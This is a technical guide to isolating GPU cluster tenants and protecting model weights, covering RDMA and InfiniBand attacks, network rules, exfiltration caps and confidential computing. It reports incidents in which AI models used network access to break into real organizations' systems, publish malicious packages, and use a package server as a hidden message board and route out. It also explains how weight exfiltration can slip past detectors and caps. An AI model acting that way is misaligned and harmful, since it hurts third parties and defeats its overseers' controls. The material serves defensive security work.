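By day, the deployed model gets positions 1–4 and the fine-tuning job gets positions 5–8, so no GPU is left unassigned. The provider should match the GPUs by physical position, because software may number them differently. In one of NVIDIA's sample listings, the GPU numbered 0 in software is in position 2. A mismatch could give a virtual machine a GPU from the other tenant's partition.

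Another reason for the company not to lend GPU 3 by itself is that the fine-tuning job would need a partition of five GPUs, which isn't on the list. MIG is already a poor fit for GPU 3, and it would also cut that GPU's NVLink connections to the deployed model's other GPUs.

At night, the fine-tuning job can borrow all four serving GPUs in two ways. First, the provider could activate the eight-GPU partition, which gives the job NVLink between all eight GPUs. But the job would have to save its work and stop every evening and every morning, because Fabric Manager can't activate the partition while the job is using four of the partition's eight GPUs.

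The simpler choice is to keep the partitions as they are and start a second virtual machine for the job on positions 1–4. The two virtual machines would communicate over the scale-out network, which the job already uses to reach its GPUs in other servers. In the morning, the provider would shut down only the second virtual machine, deactivate its partition, and clear and reset those four GPUs, while training continued on the other four.

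## Restricting which machines a job can reach over the network

When the fine-tuning job borrows GPUs 0–3 at night, its two virtual machines exchange gradients over the scale-out network. That network also reaches the provider's other servers, including ones that other customers rent. NVLink partitions don't restrict traffic on this network, so the provider needs to limit separately which machines each job can contact.

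### Why the host's firewall misses RDMA

Ordinary network traffic passes through the operating system's kernel at both ends, so a firewall in the kernel can drop packets to or from a forbidden address. RDMA skips the kernel to save time. A program puts its request in a queue that the network card reads directly, and the card fetches the data from memory by DMA and sends it. The receiving card also bypasses its machine's software, as *A Double-Edged Sword* (2019) explains, so a firewall in either kernel cannot inspect the data.

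Encryption in the kernel also misses RDMA traffic. *MACsec-Protected RDMA on DPUs* (Inavolu and Hasan, 2026) gives the example of a deployed model that runs prefill on one server and decoding on another. Its KV cache crosses the network in readable form unless the network hardware encrypts it.

Standard Linux lets an administrator restrict which network partition a program uses, but it has no way to approve RDMA connections one by one. The kernel takes part in setting up a connection, so in principle it could refuse one, but Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *MTRDMA* that Linux passes the set-up commands to the network card without interpreting them.

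### What the network card checks

The network card therefore has to protect the memory. Suppose the fine-tuning job lets its program on another server write gradients into memory on the example server. The set-up has five steps:

1. The receiving program creates a protection domain, a container for memory and connections that may be used together.
2. It registers a memory region, which is a range of addresses that the card may access. According to RDMAmojo's *ibv_reg_mr()* (2012), each registration produces a local key for the program's own requests and a remote key for requests from other machines.
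3. It creates a queue pair, which is its end of the connection.
4. The two programs exchange their queue pair numbers, starting sequence numbers, remote keys and memory addresses, usually over an ordinary network connection.
5. Each program tells its card which remote queue pair to communicate with.

The memory region and the queue pair each have flags that permit or forbid remote reads and writes (*The Computer System Trail* (2026)). When a request arrives, the card first looks for a matching connection and checks the sequence number. It then uses the remote key to check whether that connection may use the memory in the way requested (Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022), in *NeVerMore*).

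Suppose the region starts at address 1,000,000, is 65,536 bytes long, and allows remote writes but not reads. It therefore ends at 1,065,536.

| Request, with the correct remote key | Result |
|---|---|
| Write 4,096 bytes at 1,010,000 | Permitted |
| Write 4,096 bytes at 1,064,000 | Refused: the write would run 2,560 bytes past the end |
| Read 4,096 bytes at 1,010,000 | Refused: the region allows only writes |
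| Write 4,096 bytes at 1,010,000 through a queue pair in another protection domain | Refused: the region belongs to a different domain |

A remote key grants memory access to whoever presents it, without checking who they are. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025) warns that a leaked key or an overly large memory region can let one tenant read or corrupt another's data without any software check detecting it. The paper suggests giving each tenant a separate protection domain and using keys that expire quickly and cover little memory.

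### Weak keys, and what changed

Remote keys are useful only if attackers can't guess them. *ReDMArk* (Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues, 2021) showed that it was unsafe to assume they can't, and demonstrated forged packets and unauthorized memory access. Taranov and Rothenberger's code release for the paper lists ten weaknesses, including keys with too little randomness, a key generator that restarts from a fixed state, and one generator shared by different users of a card. Another is putting every connection in a single protection domain, which removes the protection in the last row of the table above.

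A year later, Taranov and colleagues showed that a network card can fail to keep its users' connections apart. In their attack, a user with no special privileges inserted requests into another user's connection on the same card and gained access to networked storage drives. The sequence numbers meant to make the card reject stray packets delayed the attack by at most 1.6 seconds. Encrypting all traffic between the two hosts didn't help, because both users' packets went through the same encrypted channel.

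Those users shared a card without virtual functions, so the experiment doesn't show that the attack works between virtual machines when each has its own virtual function. The example server can avoid sharing cards between virtual machines by giving each one four whole cards, one per GPU.

Giving each tenant a whole network card also protects availability. When Wang and colleagues had one tenant open 100 connections on a shared card, another tenant's throughput fell from 91.5 to 3.3 gigabits per second, even though the link was carrying only about 38 of its 100 gigabits per second. The connections had filled a small cache on the card, and earlier research cited in the paper found that virtual functions don't divide this cache. A software quota cut the loss to 0.08%, but Wang and colleagues don't consider it a security boundary because it runs inside the tenant's own process.

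Newer network designs fix some of these weaknesses. Ultra Ethernet is an industry standard whose security design drew on *ReDMArk*. A trusted service has to assign each job an ID. Each request includes this ID, and the receiver uses it to decide whether to accept the request (*Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (2025)). Operators can also turn on encryption for a group of machines called a secure domain. All members of a domain share one key, so each job should have its own domain. Otherwise, a key leaked from one job could expose another's traffic.

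*The Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) Transport* (Sohan, Spada and colleagues, 2026) describes a different design by engineers at OpenAI, Microsoft, NVIDIA and other companies, which is already in production. MRC keeps the existing way of registering memory but removes support for remote reads. This change was meant to simplify training traffic, but it also prevents someone with a stolen key from using MRC to read the memory, though they may still be able to overwrite it. This protection is lost if the card also accepts ordinary RDMA connections to the same region. MRC's feature list doesn't include encryption, and *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026) notes that RDMA in general still has none built in.

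Buyers should ask how a card generates its keys, but a cluster's security shouldn't depend on those keys being hard to guess. If the network blocks an attacker's packets, the attacker can't use a guessed key.

### InfiniBand partitions

On InfiniBand, a partition is a group of network ports that may exchange traffic, identified by a 16-bit partition key, or P_Key. Fifteen bits hold the partition's number, and the remaining bit marks the port as a full or limited member. Full members can reach every port in the partition, while limited members can reach only full members. If a storage server is a full member and its clients are limited members, the clients can all use the storage but can't contact one another through that partition.

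A program called the subnet manager gives every port its address and writes a list of permitted P_Keys into each card. Every data packet includes a P_Key, and the receiving card drops the packet if the key isn't on its list. Switches can make the same check, and operators should turn it on so that separation doesn't depend entirely on the cards.

Unlike a remote key, a P_Key is not secret, so partitions are only as safe as the lists, which other InfiniBand keys help protect. The M_Key stops a rogue host from reconfiguring devices, and the SA_Key protects sensitive operations on the subnet manager's records (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, 2026). Taranov and colleagues found that a machine's administrator could change its card's InfiniBand address, which engineers generally believed only the subnet manager could do. The subnet manager sometimes took several seconds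 to correct the address, which left enough time to send forged packets.

Nanos and colleagues tested 32 clusters from 25 GPU cloud providers for the research firm SemiAnalysis, and describe two with badly configured partitions. On one, the provider had made a new partition but left the default one active, and the testers could list 532 machines and other endpoints, some with names that identified other customers. On the other, the provider had set no M_Key. The testers' four servers couldn't reach one another over InfiniBand, yet they could see 80 machines on the network. The tests exposed names and addresses, not customers' data, but they show that the partitions weren't separating the tenants.

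The default partition was open to the testers both times. Adding a port to a private partition doesn't remove it from the default one, so an auditor who only checks that the private P_Key is present will miss the problem. The auditor should read the full P_Key list for every port. A tenant's port may need limited membership in the default partition to reach the subnet manager, but it should never have full membership.

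### Virtual networks on Ethernet

Ethernet clusters use virtual networks for the same purpose. A VLAN adds a 12-bit network number to each packet, which allows about 4,000 separate networks. VXLAN wraps the packet inside another one and uses a 24-bit number, which allows about 16.8 million. Equipment at the edge of the network adds the number and delivers the packet only to machines in the same virtual network, but neither method encrypts the traffic. Both can carry RoCEv2, the usual form of RDMA on Ethernet, because it travels inside ordinary IP packets.

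The separation fails if a tenant can choose its own network number or send packets directly over the physical network underneath. Nanos and colleagues found storage systems that customers could reach over that underlying network, and ordinary networks with no VLANs or VXLANs.

### Rules in the host, the switch or a network processor

A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processor, memory and operating system. It can apply network rules to a server's traffic without using the server's CPU. Amazon does this in its cloud with Nitro cards, which customers can't log in to even when they rent the whole server.

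The table compares where a provider can put the rules. "Host" here includes the hypervisor.

| Where the rules are | What they can tell apart | If an attacker takes over one virtual machine | If an attacker takes over the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall inside the virtual machine | Individual programs, but not their RDMA traffic | The attacker can remove them | The attacker can remove them |
| Firewall in the hypervisor | Virtual machines, but only for traffic that passes through the hypervisor | They hold | The attacker can remove them |
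| Switch | Ports, addresses and network numbers | They hold for traffic that reaches the switch | They hold for the server as a whole |
| DPU that trusts the host | Virtual machines, including their RDMA traffic | They hold | The attacker may be able to rewrite them |
| DPU that doesn't trust the host | Virtual machines, including their RDMA traffic | They hold | They hold for the server as a whole |

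Network rules that apply to the server as a whole can't keep its two virtual machines separate if an attacker controls the host. The attacker can pose as either virtual machine and use every connection that either one is allowed. On the example server, the attacker could use both the public service's connections and the fine-tuning job's, even if every switch worked perfectly. Preventing this requires putting the two workloads on separate servers.

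According to Nanos and colleagues, NVIDIA's BlueField DPUs run by default in a mode that trusts the host, and an administrator of the host can reach the DPU's processor over a private link and install new software on it. In a cloud that rents out whole servers, that administrator is often the customer the DPU is supposed to confine. The testers had checked only a handful of providers for this link, and found it open on at least one host. A zero-trust mode closes the link. Reinstalling the host's operating system doesn't clean the DPU, so a provider that rents out bare servers should also reinstall the DPU's software and firmware between customers.

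Besides checking network numbers, programmable switches can verify who sent each RDMA request, control access and keep logs. Xing, Hsu and colleagues built Bedrock, which does this without slowing data transfers or requiring changes to the servers' network cards, but many clusters lack programmable switches.

For the example cluster, the provider should put rules in both the switches and zero-trust DPUs. If the same control plane writes both sets of rules, one bad entry could let traffic through both, so they wouldn't count as two independent layers under RAND's definition. A different team should at least review one of the two sets.

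### Allowed connections for the example cluster

The provider runs separate networks for management, storage, training, the public service and grading. The table lists every connection that a machine may open. Replies can return over the same connection, and the network blocks everything else.

| Network | Who may open a connection | To | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public service | Users, through a gateway | Deployed model | Requests |
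| Public service | Deployed model | Code tool | Code to run |
| Training | The fine-tuning job's machines | One another | Gradients and partial results |
| Grading | Fine-tuning job | Grader | Attempts; only numbers come back |
| Storage | Fine-tuning job | Its own storage area | Starting weights, training data and checkpoints |
| Storage | Evaluation machines, including the grader | Finished weights, tests and grading code (read only); results (write only) | Testing and approval |
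| Storage | Deployed model | Approved weights (read only); logs (write only) | Loading the model and keeping records |
| Management | Administrators, through one login server | Hypervisors, DPUs, switches and the servers' management controllers | Maintenance, with a second person's approval for any change to the rules |
| Management | Monitoring server | Monitoring tools on each host | Temperatures, errors and use |

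The code tool can't open any connections, so a customer who takes it over can only use it to reply to the deployed model. Network rules can't distinguish between storage areas or file permissions, so the storage software has to enforce those restrictions. The rules also don't limit how much data a permitted connection carries, so a bandwidth cap is needed for that.

By day the deployed model needs NVLink between its GPUs but not their scale-out network cards, so the provider should keep the cards out of every partition until the evening. The provider should add them to the training partition during the evening handover and remove them during the morning one, before the serving virtual machine starts. If the provider forgets to remove them, a workload open to the public internet will start with a network path to the machines that hold unreleased weights.

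Small shared services can create gaps in a careful table of network rules. Most jobs expect to download software packages, look up machine names and synchronize their clocks, and administrators tend to permit these connections without much thought. Nanos and colleagues describe how models in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI used a package server first as a message board and then as a route to the internet. The fine-tuning job should therefore start from an image that already contains its packages and have no connection to a package server. It can get machine names from a fixed list and the time from its own hypervisor.

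Operators also have to configure Kubernetes to block traffic by default, because it lets containers contact one another until an administrator adds a policy against it. Nanos and colleagues found a cluster that hadn't enforced such a policy, ran software more than two years old, and exposed each server's Kubernetes agent to the internet. In an afternoon, they built an attack that ran code in a second tenant's account, which they also owned. The host's kernel usually enforces Kubernetes policies, so even a correct policy may not restrict RDMA traffic.

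### Anthropic's open test environment

In July 2026 Anthropic searched 141,006 records of cybersecurity tests for signs that its models had reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports three cases in which a Claude model had broken into a real organization's systems. The models were supposed to attack fictional companies inside a test environment that an outside partner, Irregular, had built. They were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access without Anthropic or Irregular knowing.

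The models didn't have to defeat any isolation. In the most serious case, a model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. The two organizations Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed the break-ins. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January, which its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as severe. Anthropic criticizes its models' behavior in these cases, but believes none of them would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

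The test machines had no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems, so isolation protected those systems, but the harm was to third parties. A requirement that covers only the operator's own weights and data would not have addressed this risk, which is a good reason to restrict outgoing connections even from machines that contain nothing valuable.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had relied largely on a single layer of security, the configuration of the environment. In April, before it discovered the incidents, Anthropic began a security effort in which it set its own computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default but overlooked tests in partners' environments. It now asks partners to let a test environment contact only the model's own API unless a test needs the internet, and to verify this before every evaluation.

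The same practice would suit the example cluster. Before each job starts, a script inside its virtual machine should try to reach an outside address and a machine from every forbidden row and column of the company's plan, using both ordinary connections and RDMA. It should also try one connection of each kind that ought to work, because a test that only looks for blocked connections will also pass when the network is broken. On the InfiniBand cluster where four servers couldn't reach one another, a test that tried only those four would have reported perfect isolation.

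### Monitoring tools on the public internet

Incoming connections also need to be restricted. Between March and May 2026, the security company Lava scanned the internet for DCGM Exporter, an NVIDIA tool that publishes a GPU's model, activity, memory use and errors so that operators can monitor it. According to Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring*, Lava found more than 2,000 servers that exposed this information without a password or encryption. The servers contained over 12,000 GPUs and belonged to nearly 300 organizations.

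Lava also found 12,096 hosts on which a general monitoring tool, Node Exporter, revealed details of InfiniBand or RoCE network cards. These included firmware versions, which an attacker can use to choose which known flaws to try. An outsider can't get the weights or users' prompts from any of this data, but can see which servers are busy and what software might be vulnerable.

About a quarter of the exposed DCGM Exporter servers also left debugging pages open, which let an attacker crash the tool by sending enough requests to exhaust its memory. The attack could also slow training or inference on the same host. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026), an entry in a Spanish government agency's database, rates the flaw's severity at 8.2 out of 10. Operators should install version 4.8.2 or later. They should also set the tool to listen only on the management network, because the update doesn't make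 the ordinary monitoring pages private.

It isn't always clear who is responsible for this. Voltage Park, the GPU cloud with the most exposed hosts, said that its customers had installed all the public copies of DCGM Exporter and most of those of Node Exporter. A provider that refuses incoming connections by default would block outside access to these tools, whoever installed them. The contract for the example cluster should specify who can open a port to the internet, and the provider should scan its public addresses from outside to find ports opened by mistake.

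The scan should include the servers' management controllers, small computers that can restart a server or reinstall its software even when its main CPU is off. Lava's co-founder Yakir Kadkoda told SecurityBrief that an attacker who takes over one of these controllers can keep control even after the operator rebuilds the server. Strong passwords aren't enough if the controller still accepts an old, insecure login protocol from the internet, so Lava recommends taking controllers off the public internet.

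## Moving weights from training to serving

The example cluster's network rules block nearly all traffic, but the fine-tuning job's 1 TB of weights still has to reach the serving GPUs through storage when the job ends. The table shows a release path for the weights.

| Step | What happens | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Freeze | The job saves its final weights, encrypted and in the format that serving uses, and storage makes the files read-only | Changes between testing and release | Anything harmful that training already put into the weights |
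| 2. Hash and sign | A separate service fingerprints every file and signs the list | Unnoticed changes after signing | A thief who has the signing key |
| 3. Approve | Two people review the test results and sign the same list | A release by one insider or one stolen account | Bad behavior that the tests didn't trigger |
| 4. Copy | A one-way link or a broker moves the encrypted files | An attack on training from the serving side | Theft from the serving side, which now has a copy |
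| 5. Verify | The server recomputes the fingerprints and checks both signatures | Damaged, swapped or outdated files | A server on which an attacker has disabled the check |
| 6. Decrypt | The company sends the key only to an accelerator that passes attestation | Reading the weights on the host, the disk or the network | Leaks through the model's own answers |

### What a signature proves

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing one bit of the file produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. OpenSSF, an open-source security group, runs a model-signing project that applies this to whole models, and NVIDIA signs model versions in the project's format. The signer lists every file with its hash, including weights and configuration files, and signs the list as a unit. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* introduces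 a tool that also has the person verifying a model name the identity that should have signed it, and rejects valid signatures from any other identity.

Signing matters because, as Google (2025) points out, nobody can detect tampering by inspecting a model's weights. For the same reason, a valid signature is no evidence that the weights were safe when signed. Google adds that model files sometimes contain code, so the server should accept only formats that can't contain code.

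The fine-tuning job shouldn't hold the signing key, because a compromised package inside the job could then sign anything. The server should also refuse versions older than the current one unless someone approves the rollback, because an old release with a known flaw still has valid signatures.

The hashes have to match the files the server will load. Training and serving software often arrange the same weights differently, and *WeightBridge* (2026) explains that moving weights between them means converting the layout instead of copying bytes. Operators may also quantize the weights, rounding them to fewer bits to save memory. Both changes produce new hashes, so a signature on the training checkpoint can't verify the converted files. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif proposes signing both the full-precision and the quantized weights. The company should also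 run its evaluation on the converted files, because rounding can change a model's behavior.

The company could model its approval process on the controls for employees' access to weights in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). An employee logs in with a physical security key, gives a reason and needs a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically. For a release, the second person would check that the test report and the release list contain the same hashes, since nobody can review a trillion numbers.

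At 2 GB per second, the server can hash 1 TB in about eight minutes, and it can split the work across several processors because each file has its own hash. Before hashing, the server should copy the files to a place where nothing else can write. Otherwise an attacker could swap a file between the check and the load, exploiting the same kind of race condition that made NVIDIA's Container Toolkit vulnerable.

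Thiergart and colleagues propose that the accelerator block the host's access to accelerator memory before decrypting anything, and encrypt its results before restoring that access. They warn that current accelerators still can't stop an attacker from extracting data by combining individually authorized operations.

### One-way links and brokers

A data diode is a link that can physically carry data in only one direction, such as an optical fiber with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. The receiver can't request lost packets, so the sender has to repeat data or add error correction, and the receiver uses the hashes to check that everything arrived. A diode from training to serving stops an attacker in the deployed model from using the release path to reach the training network. It doesn't stop an attacker from sending weights out of the training network, because data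 can still flow in that direction.

A broker is a machine that accepts a release from one side, checks it and offers it to the other, so the two sides never connect directly. It can reject unsigned files before they reach serving, which a diode alone can't do. However, an attacker who takes over the broker may gain a route in both directions. The example cluster's storage server already acts as a broker, which is adequate for a company aiming at RAND's SL2 if the storage software enforces the read and write permissions.

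Thiergart and colleagues are much stricter. They forbid network connections between weight enclaves and require encrypted physical media for any transfer too large for an enclave's outbound limit. Carrying a disk across a building is slow but workable for a model that changes every few weeks.

### Weight updates during reinforcement learning

The workers that generate rollouts need new weights every few training steps, and sending those weights through storage is slow. *Laminar* (2025) reports that preparing a 4 GB piece of a 32-billion-parameter model for transfer took about 8 seconds, and moving it to or from storage over an ordinary network took another 10 to 20 seconds.

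Newer systems transfer weights without passing them through storage. *fabric-lib* (2025) reports that existing software takes tens to hundreds of seconds to update a trillion-parameter model, and describes a system that does it in 1.3 seconds, from 256 training GPUs to 128 inference GPUs. At 8 bits per weight, one copy of the model is 1 TB, so the system moved at least 6 terabits per second, about the capacity of fifteen 400-gigabit links.

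Manual approval is too slow for frequent weight updates. Suppose a fine-tuning job sends new weights to its rollout workers every five minutes, and testing and approving each update takes an hour. In what *WeightBridge* calls synchronous mode, the workers wait for each update and sit idle for most of the day. In asynchronous mode, they keep using old weights, so the job learns from attempts by a model that is about twelve updates out of date.

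The approvals would also soon become a weak check. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that its employees' review of commands written by its coding agent was weak against even simple deception. It thinks this is probably because reviewers almost never find anything malicious, so they stop being careful. Someone approving 288 nearly identical sets of weights a day would become careless for the same reason.

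The fastest transfers leave fewer places for an automatic check. In *fabric-lib*, training GPUs write directly into the inference GPUs' memory by RDMA, and the inference servers' software doesn't detect the transfer. The system in the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) also sends weights from GPU to GPU without passing them through host memory or storage. *Laminar*, by contrast, puts relay programs in the rollout machines' host memory. A relay could check an update before passing it on, but it also leaves a copy of the weights where an attacker on the host can read it.

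Some automatic checks are still practical. *fabric-lib* sets at the start which GPU will send which weights to which other GPU, so an operator could turn that schedule into network rules that block all other transfers. The receiving side could put each update in a spare area of memory, check its version number, names and sizes, and switch over only when the set is complete. The *Laguna* system clears the KV cache after each update, so the cache never mixes tokens from two versions of the model. These measures catch mistakes and outsiders but not a compromised trainer, because the trainer has permission to send any weights.

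### One security zone or two

The company could put the trainer and the rollout workers in one security zone and treat weight updates as internal traffic, like gradients. Alternatively, it could give each its own zone and guard the connection between them. Separate GPUs aren't enough to make separate zones. The *Laguna* trainer and inference fleet, for example, use physically separate pools, but a fast interconnect joins them.

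Rollout workers are more exposed than the trainer because they process whatever tools and test environments return. Putting them in a separate zone could limit what an attacker who took one over could do to training. But the boundary has to allow traffic both ways, because weight updates go out to the workers and their attempts come back. It also needs high bandwidth, since sending 1 TB every five minutes takes an average of 27 Gbit/s for each copy. And because both zones contain the latest weights, a thief only needs to break into the weaker one.

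One zone is the better choice for the example job because its main risk is theft. The grader and any tools that run code would sit outside that zone, and the final weights would still go through the six-step release path. A company that worries more about sabotage of its training runs than about theft could reasonably split the loop across zones.

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues also requires a single zone to fit in one facility, so a job could not borrow rollout GPUs in another city. They list distributed training as an open question. Their only suggestion, which they call speculative, is reinforcement learning that synchronizes gradients once a day using physical media.

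### Capping outgoing traffic

Weights are much larger than most data that thieves steal. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argued in 2024 that their size might make them much easier to secure. If every route out of the zone is slow, a thief who controls all the machines inside still needs a long time to copy the weights out.

One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, and dividing that by the speed of the link gives the shortest possible time for a theft. The last two columns show the same theft after compression.

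| Outgoing limit | 1 TB | Compressed to 1/16 | Compressed to 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 Gbit/s (one GPU's network card) | 20 seconds | 1.3 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 83 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 6 days | 22 hours |

No security team could react in time to a theft at 400 Gbit/s, but at 1 Mbit/s it would have three months to notice a theft of uncompressed weights. The bandwidth cap doesn't detect theft, so its effectiveness depends on monitoring and response.

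Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had put in place preliminary egress bandwidth controls, which cap the rate at which data can leave the environments that contain its weights. It described them as more experimental than its other measures. An early benefit was that setting the limits forced the company to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. It expected the limits to become low enough over time to make theft before detection very difficult, even for an attacker who had already compromised much of its network. It also saw them as preparation for possibly moving weights to networks with no outside connection. By February 2026 it claimed only that the caps make stealing "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. Neither description gives the limits, so outsiders can't work out how many hours or days they would add to a theft. Anthropic's protections also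 don't cover attackers such as state hackers who target it specifically and insiders with access to the systems that process weights.

Like the network rules, the cap shouldn't depend on the host's software. Thiergart and colleagues require hardware to enforce it, and the simplest way is to use a port that can't run faster than the cap. The cap should apply only to outgoing traffic, so that servers can still load new weights at full speed.

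### Compression and theft in parts

The compressed columns come from *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), which reports 16-fold to 100-fold compression with little loss. Ordinary compression must produce a model that runs efficiently, but a thief can accept damage to the model and repair it later with more training.

The lower figure has better support. A 1.5-billion-parameter model compressed about 16-fold and then repaired scored 54.9% on a standard knowledge test, against 56.5% for the original. A 7-billion-parameter model lost more even with milder compression, but it got much less repair training. The highest figures are based on how closely a larger model's compressed weights resembled the originals, not on a full test of the resulting model. The 16-fold figure is also relative to 16 bits per weight. If the company's 1 TB is already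 stored at 8 bits, the same method would shrink it about eightfold, and the theft would take about 12 days at 1 Mbit/s. A prudent operator should still plan around the 1/16 column.

A thief can also take the weights in parts over months. A rate cap doesn't limit the total, so the operator needs a running count of everything that leaves, with an alarm set well below the size of the compressed model. However, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out that a model stolen over months or years may have lost its value by the time the thief has all of it.

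A cap on output does not protect small files. If the fine-tuning job trained only a small set of added weights, the secret part might be 10 to 200 MB. *Text compression can help secure model weights* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a team of about 20 people receives around 0.7 GB of model output a day, enough to hide a file of that size in 20 minutes to 8 hours. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their cap assumes the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and they call for other controls where that isn't true.

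### Many exits and legitimate traffic

The operator needs to cap the total outbound traffic from all servers as well as the traffic from each one. If 1,000 servers each contain the model and each may send 1 Mbit/s, an attacker who compromises all of them can extract 1 TB in a little over two hours. Identical servers usually run identical software, so a single flaw could let an attacker compromise them all.

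The exits may also belong to different companies. Anthropic offers its main models directly and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams, which would include teams at those three companies. A cap on Anthropic's own network wouldn't restrict a cloud provider's staff.

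The hardest limit on lowering the cap is the traffic that paying users need. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that OpenAI outputs roughly 1 TB of text a day and that a frontier model's weights are about the same size, so with a cap alone, sending out the weights would take about one day. One terabyte a day averages 93 Mbit/s, close to the middle row of the table. A commenter on their post estimated 1 to 10 TB for both the daily output of one data center and the weights, which leaves the ratio about the same.

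Operators have to set the allowance above average traffic to cover busy periods, and a thief could use the spare capacity. If the allowance is 1.7 times the average, matching the busiest minute in Microsoft's traffic, the thief could use the spare 0.7 TB a day and finish in about a day and a half without delaying most answers. A thief who used the whole allowance would displace every customer's answer, and someone would notice.

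Shrinking legitimate outgoing traffic lets the operator lower the cap. Rinberg and colleagues used language models to compress chatbot conversations losslessly to about a tenth of their size, which would stretch a one-day theft to about ten days. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's reasoning text before an answer leaves the zone. Images matter more than either measure. Under Brown and colleagues' assumptions, a thief with 200,000 user accounts would need about six months to extract a compressed 1.8-trillion-parameter model hidden in text answers, but less than four days if each account also received one image a day. Image generation should therefore run on servers that don't contain the language model's weights.

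The operator can also check the model's responses for leaked weights. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) replayed prompts on a trusted server and compared its tokens with those from the suspect server. Small numerical differences occasionally produce different tokens even on uncompromised servers, so they combined evidence from many responses. They caught every simulated leak by an attacker who lacked the random seed used to sample tokens, typically within 6 to 14 responses. An attacker who knew the seed could avoid detection for all 250 responses in the test by leaking a few hundredths of a bit per token. Leaking 1 TB of weights at that rate would be very slow, but a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,500 tokens at 0.03 bits per token.

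The example company can use low caps because its serving traffic is small. If the deployed model and the rollout workers each produce 20,000 tokens per second, at about four bytes per token, each stream is about 0.64 Mbit/s of plain text.

| Route out of the machines that contain weights | Cap |
|---|---|
| Deployed model to the user gateway and code tool | 1 Mbit/s |
| Fine-tuning job to the grader | 1 Mbit/s |
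| Monitoring and management | 0.1 Mbit/s |
| Storage to anything outside | No connection |

Together these allow 2.1 Mbit/s, so stealing 1 TB would take 44 days, or just under 3 days if it were shrunk to a sixteenth of the size. The company should set its alarms and staff nights and weekends so that it can cut every route within two days of the start of a theft.

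## Encrypting and attesting accelerator workloads

The cloud provider's staff control the host and could copy weights straight out of its memory, which a cap on outgoing traffic would not prevent. GPU confidential computing is the main hardware defense against this. It encrypts data wherever the host could reach it and gives the company that owns the weights signed evidence of what is running before the company sends the decryption key.

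The same mode also protects against customers. Someone who escaped from the serving virtual machine and took over the hypervisor could rewrite the IOMMU's tables, but couldn't read the fine-tuning job's memory. The mode therefore counts as a separate layer under RAND's definition.

### From boot to the first computation

To encrypt and attest a workload, the GPU needs a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU encrypts with a key that the hypervisor doesn't have. Intel's version is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

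NVIDIA has published little about how its GPUs join in. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced the system together on an H100 from patents, open-source drivers and experiments. Their account and the white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur give roughly this sequence:

1. The provider turns confidential mode on and resets the GPU, because the setting takes effect only after a reset.
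2. The GPU starts from code built permanently into the chip, its hardware root of trust. Each stage of firmware checks NVIDIA's signature on the next stage before running it.
3. The GPU records hashes of its firmware, called measurements, and closes most of its control registers and memory to the host.
4. The driver in the confidential virtual machine and the GPU agree on a shared secret, using a key exchange that an eavesdropper can't reconstruct. They derive a separate key for each kind of traffic, 44 in all on an H100.
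5. The virtual machine collects signed reports from the CPU and the GPU and sends them to the company's key server.
6. If the reports pass, the key server sends the key that decrypts the weights.
7. The weights cross to the GPU in encrypted form, and the first computation runs.
8. When the job ends, the GPU erases its memory and session keys before the host can reach that memory again.

Gu and colleagues tested step 3 by reading the H100's whole register space from the host. They found that 7.94% of locations returned data with the mode off and 0.02% with it on. NVIDIA hasn't documented what the remaining 1,042 readable locations contain.

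### What attestation checks

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique private key into each GPU, where software can't read it. At every boot, the GPU combines a built-in secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, which it uses to sign its attestation reports. A chain of certificates links the second key to the first and the first to NVIDIA.

An H100's attestation report has room for 64 measurements, which the verifier compares with the values NVIDIA publishes for that version of the firmware and driver. The verifier also sends a fresh random number that the GPU has to include in the report. If the provider installs old firmware with a known flaw after a GPU passes, it can't present the earlier report at the next check, because that report contains the earlier number.

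The CPU signs a similar report about the virtual machine. The company's key server should make all the checks below before it releases anything. The last check is sensible but not a standard requirement.

| Check | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Signatures lead back to NVIDIA and to Intel or AMD | Imitation hardware |
| No certificate on the way has been revoked | A device whose key the vendor knows to be compromised |
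| The report contains the current random number | An old report |
| Measurements match the approved list | Altered or outdated firmware, or a different virtual machine |
| The GPU is in full confidential mode | NVIDIA's development mode, which reopens performance counters |
| The CPU and GPU are on the company's own list of devices | Genuine hardware in an unknown place |

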